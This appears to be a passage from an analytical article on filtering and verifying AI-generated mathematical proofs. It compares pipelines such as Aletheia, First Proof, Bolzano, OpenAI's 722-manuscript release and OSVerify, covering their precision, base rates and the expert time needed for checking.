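The 50 answers to unintended questions arose because the prompt did not explain the database's conventions. Aletheia often used a legitimate but unintended meaning of a technical term, such as "convolution", which can refer to two different operations. Screening out all 50 would have cut the load only from about 15 answers to 11.5, because the 137 flawed proofs would have remained. But some of the 50 took considerable effort to diagnose, and adding the definitions to the prompt would have taken almost no effort.

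Aletheia solved problem 75 as the website stated it, and the website had copied the statement accurately from a 1995 paper by Erdős. Outside experts then pointed out that Erdős's own formulation was flawed. Definitions would not have helped here, and a Lean proof of that statement would have had the same defect.

The human grading was also inexact. Of the five mathematicians who graded the original answer to problem 1051, four accepted it and one rejected it because a key step appealed to "standard comparison theorems". They still disagreed after a debate, so the team published a proof from another run.

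The slowest step was finding out whether a correct answer was already in the literature. The team at one point counted nine new solutions, while *From Solvers to Research* gives five and the revised paper gives four. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose writers apparently didn't know that Erdős had asked the question, had already settled Problem 1089. The team's experts thought that none of the four new solutions would make a research paper on its own, and that some were at the level of student exercises. Feng and colleagues conclude that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than hard.

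The 13 valid answers imply a base rate of at least 1.9 percent. Because the verifier passed 30 percent of all answers, it could have raised the share of valid ones by a factor of 3.3 at most, even if it rejected none of them. An audit of the rejected answers would have shown only roughly how many valid ones were lost. If experts had read 150 of the 488 rejected answers and found none valid, the other 338 could still have included about ten valid answers, which would mean the verifier had rejected more than 40 percent of all valid answers.

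Human graders, most of them not experts in the relevant fields, served as a second filter and cut the pool to 27 candidates before specialists looked closely. Feng and colleagues accept that the fast pace may have made the judgments noisier.

### First Proof's two batches

Unlike the problems in the Erdős run, which might have had no reachable solution, First Proof's problems all had one, because the contributors had already proved the results. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes an internal model's work on the first batch in February. OpenAI published attempts at all ten problems. Six days later, after hearing from experts, it thought at least five of the attempts had a high chance of being correct. It had given up on its proof for problem 2, and several others were still under review.

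If the five proofs hold up, and if OpenAI was initially confident in those five and problem 2, it was right about five proofs out of six. A reader who checked only those six would have done better than one who checked all ten. With so few proofs, though, the true precision of OpenAI's judgment could be much lower.

The ten published attempts also don't show how many attempts the model made in total. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that it retry a promising strategy, asked it to expand proofs after expert feedback, and for some problems chose the best of several attempts. This human selection was also a filter, and nobody recorded what was discarded. OpenAI acknowledged that the process was less clean than a controlled evaluation should be.

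Mathematicians disagreed about how good the first batch's results were. Daniel Litt told Scientific American that he had expected two or three clearly correct solutions from publicly available models. Scott Armstrong of Sorbonne University said colleagues were "in shock", while Kevin Barreto thought the models had struggled.

The organizers ran the second batch under tighter controls, and their referees graded all 39 solutions. On the nine problems in the *ProofCouncil* comparison, the agent had a precision of 67 percent and a single query to GPT-5.5 Pro had 44 percent, both far higher than Aletheia's 6.5 percent. This difference is weak evidence about which system has the better verifier, because problems with known proofs of moderate length are much easier than arbitrary open problems. Because the referees read every solution, the organizers lost no valid submission to screening, though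 the agent may have rejected a valid draft before submitting.

### Bolzano's 3,800 open problems

Bolzano, an open-source system developed mainly at Charles University in Prague, takes its problems from recent research papers, whose authors can often judge an answer quickly. Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues (2026), in *Bolzano*, describe four automated experiments with the following stages:

1. Language-model agents read papers and extract open problems with the definitions they need. In the later version of this step, they also search the literature and drop problems that someone has already solved.
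2. Bolzano works on each problem for two or four rounds. In each round, several provers work in parallel, then a verifier criticises their arguments and updates a shared set of notes. None of them can search the web or run code.
3. Other language-model checks compare promising claims with the question in the source paper and look for gaps in the proof.
4. People review the flagged outputs and send some of them to the authors of the source papers.

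| Source of the problems | Problems | Flagged as promising | Counted as solved | Solved share of flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New arXiv papers on combinatorics and algorithms | 1,600 | 250 | 90 | 36% |
| Papers accepted at STOC 2026, a leading theory conference | 420 | 41 | 4 | 10% |
| Papers from earlier theory conferences | 900 | 57 | 40 | 70% |
| Work linked to a combinatorics workshop | 880 | 137 | 80 | 58% |
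| Total | 3,800 | 485 | 214 | 44% |

The STOC experiment had the strictest standard of the four, which may make its result look worse than the others. It counts only the four solutions that the team checked carefully and the source papers' authors confirmed. The other three counts are estimates, based partly on language models' assessments of whether an output was right. If 36 percent of the 41 flagged STOC outputs were right, as the team estimates for the arXiv papers, the count would be about 15 instead of 4.

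Zámečník and colleagues received feedback from authors on many of the results and think it supports their estimates. Letting language models both select the candidates and help count the successes is still risky, because the model that estimates precision may miss the same mistakes as the screen. For two of the four confirmed results, the source papers' authors reviewed only the main idea. One of these was a convex polynomial with rational coefficients that is zero at a single point with irrational coordinates and positive everywhere else. Minimising it is therefore an optimisation problem whose only solution cannot be written in rational numbers.

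The table can't show which model was best because the first two experiments used GPT-5.5 for four rounds, while the last two used GPT-5.6 Sol for two rounds on different problems. The team also changed its screening along the way.

The later audits included a check for the error that produced Aletheia's 50 unintended solutions. An auditing model receives the source paper and treats the extracted problem only as a hint. It must find the passage that asks the question and judge separately whether the proof is substantially correct. The candidate fails if either point remains unresolved. This should catch proofs of badly extracted problems, but it may also reject a valid proof when the source paper states its question vaguely.

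The 214 solutions imply a base rate of about 5.6 percent, if the estimates are right and the screen missed nothing. Nobody systematically reviewed the other 3,315 outputs, and Zámečník and colleagues warn that some may contain solutions.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026 was larger and more ambitious. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company gave an internal model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. Some of the results concern some of the best-known questions in theoretical computer science, such as the Unique Games Conjecture and the speed of matrix multiplication.

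OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that an average result used about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. If each unsuccessful problem took as long, the total would be about 32 hours for each group of results, still far less than the work of checking them. First Proof needed about one and a half expert-days to check a solution of at most twelve pages. At that rate, checking 722 manuscripts would take about 1,080 expert-days, or more than four years of one person's work.

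Lean proofs greatly reduce this work, but only about 42 percent of the main results had one, compared with all ten in August. If each group has one main result, about 156 groups had a Lean proof and 216 did not. OpenAI said it would add more formalizations as it obtained them.

The repository's introduction, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), states that the manuscripts are at different stages of verification and that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". The warning is fair, but it applies to more than half of the release, so it doesn't help a reader decide which proofs to distrust.

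Retraction Watch reported that the first withdrawals came the next day and covered three manuscripts affected by the same sign error. One of them, on a question about eight-dimensional geometric objects called abelian eightfolds, is dated September 18, so OpenAI had apparently held it for more than two weeks before publication. The error came to light within a day of publication.

Three manuscripts out of 722 is 0.4 percent, but that figure includes only errors that somebody found, reported and confirmed within a day, so it is not the release's error rate. Reviewers should count groups of results as well as manuscripts, because one mistake can invalidate several papers.

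A random sample would give a much better estimate. If experts checked 60 of the 216 unformalized groups and every main result was correct, they could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of the groups had a false main result. At First Proof's rate, this would take at least 90 expert-days, and more for groups with several manuscripts. It would be reasonable for OpenAI to pay for this before its next release.

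OpenAI disclosed how many problems it attempted, so readers can tell that about 3,600 have no published result. The model may have found nothing on most of them, or OpenAI's checks may have rejected some valid proofs. Outsiders can't rerun the model to find out, because OpenAI hasn't released it.

### OSVerify in use

OSVerify, which proposes possible errors and then validates each one, has had two kinds of practical test. In the first, Nie and colleagues used it to review 11 OpenAI preprints, each on a central problem in its field. They ran it with frontier models instead of the weak ones in their benchmark tests. It found a mistake in every preprint, but none overturned a main conclusion. Human experts confirmed that the mistakes were real, and OpenAI's internal models had missed them.

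Eleven papers are too few to support a strong conclusion about others. If they were a random sample of similar preprints, as many as 24 percent of those preprints could have a false main conclusion, which matters to someone who wants to use the theorems. At least 76 percent would contain a nontrivial mistake, a problem for anyone who has to learn from the proofs.

In the second test, OSVerify was part of a system that tried to solve open problems in relative Langlands duality, a framework that connects certain integrals in number theory with special values of functions called L-functions. The solver was a coding agent with added mathematical skills, and it worked without a formal proof checker. The system proved three open statements, two about the structure of an algebra in the theory and one about how certain operators interact. Mathematicians had previously needed extra assumptions to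 prove the third. OSVerify passed the final proofs, and experts then confirmed them.

This shows that a filter without formal proofs can help produce valid results in a very technical field. Nie and colleagues report three successes, but calculating the combination's success rate would also require the number of problems tried, and calculating the filter's error rates would require expert labels for the drafts it rejected. Shurui Liu, who helped develop the solver, is also the listed contributor to the preprint on the first two statements, so the choice of problems may have benefited from expertise that another project would lack.

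OSVerify also found a mistake in an early version of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for more than 50 years. Both people and 12 rounds of AI review with Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's Astra had missed the mistake. This is good evidence that repeated general reviews can keep missing the same error when a more structured search would find it. However, this is a single case, and it came to notice because the search succeeded.

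### Who should do the checking?

Three weeks before OpenAI's October release, the mathematician Henry Cohn published *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* as a guest post on Terence Tao's blog. Programmers use "technical debt" to mean work that a shortcut leaves for later. Here it means the checking that producers of unverified solutions leave to other researchers. Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton discussed the problem of unread proofs in November. Scott Aaronson defended OpenAI's release in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026).

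Many of OpenAI's manuscripts would easily be worth reviewing under the cost rule, but one can still object to how they were released, because the rule assumes that whoever passes a candidate also provides the time for its review. In the earlier example of a proof that took 1.5 expert-days to check, the threshold was 2.5 percent. A producer who ignores other people's time would use a threshold of 1 percent, and one who also ignores the harm from errors would publish everything.

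OpenAI has taken on some of the burden. It consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study, set rules for revisions and citations, and promised to fund workshops and conferences on understanding major AI results. The formal proofs probably save reviewers the most time. None of this guarantees that a qualified person will read a given manuscript whose proof hasn't been formalized.

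A company could also argue that its model speeds up mathematics enough to justify the extra reviewing. Feng and colleagues point out that such arguments are often based only on the successes and omit the time people spend on wrong proofs, subtle errors and searches for earlier work. On Tao's advice, the Aletheia team reported its failure counts prominently. Reporting expert-hours would be even more useful, because 50 correct but unintended solutions may take longer to assess than 137 flawed ones.

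People outside AI companies are also adding to the queue of papers awaiting review. Nee and colleagues found that the number of authors who submitted at least ten mathematics papers to arXiv in eight months rose by 170 percent from 2025 to 2026. Many of those authors have no verification team or budget for formalization, so a rule designed for OpenAI would leave much of the growth unaffected.

In software security, the shortage comes after a flaw is confirmed. A working exploit can confirm a flaw without a long expert review, but somebody still has to write a repair, test it and get users to install it. Confirmed flaws therefore pile up waiting for maintainers, as Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws showed in November 2026. A more precise filter would do little to shorten that queue. Sending a tested repair with each report, or ranking reports by how much damage the flaw could do,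 would help more. A correct proof, by contrast, needs no repair, so better filtering saves mathematicians' time directly.

### What the counts leave out

In none of these pipelines does anyone outside know what share of valid candidates the filters rejected.

| Pipeline | Attempted | Reached people | Outcome | Still unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia | 700 problems | 212 answers | 13 answered the intended question, 4 of them apparently new | Valid answers among the 488 rejected |
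| First Proof, first batch (OpenAI's entry) | 10 problems | 10 proofs | At least 5 thought likely to be correct | Valid attempts that staff didn't select |
| First Proof, second batch | 10 problems, four systems | 39 solutions | 6 of 9 right for one agent, 4 of 9 for a single query | Valid drafts that the systems discarded |
| Bolzano, STOC 2026 | 420 problems | 41 outputs | 4 confirmed by authors | Valid answers among the 379 unflagged outputs and the 37 others flagged |
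| Bolzano, other experiments | 3,380 problems | 444 outputs | About 210 solved, by estimate | Valid answers among 2,936 unflagged outputs; accuracy of the estimate |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | About 4,000 problems | 722 manuscripts in 372 groups | About 42% of main results formalized; 3 manuscripts withdrawn within a day | Valid proofs rejected before release; error rate of the unformalized results |
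| OSVerify as a reviewer | 11 preprints | Reported mistakes in all 11 | Real mistakes confirmed in all 11 | Mistakes it missed |
| OSVerify inside a solver | Number not reported | Proofs of 3 statements | All 3 confirmed by experts | Valid drafts it rejected; success rate |
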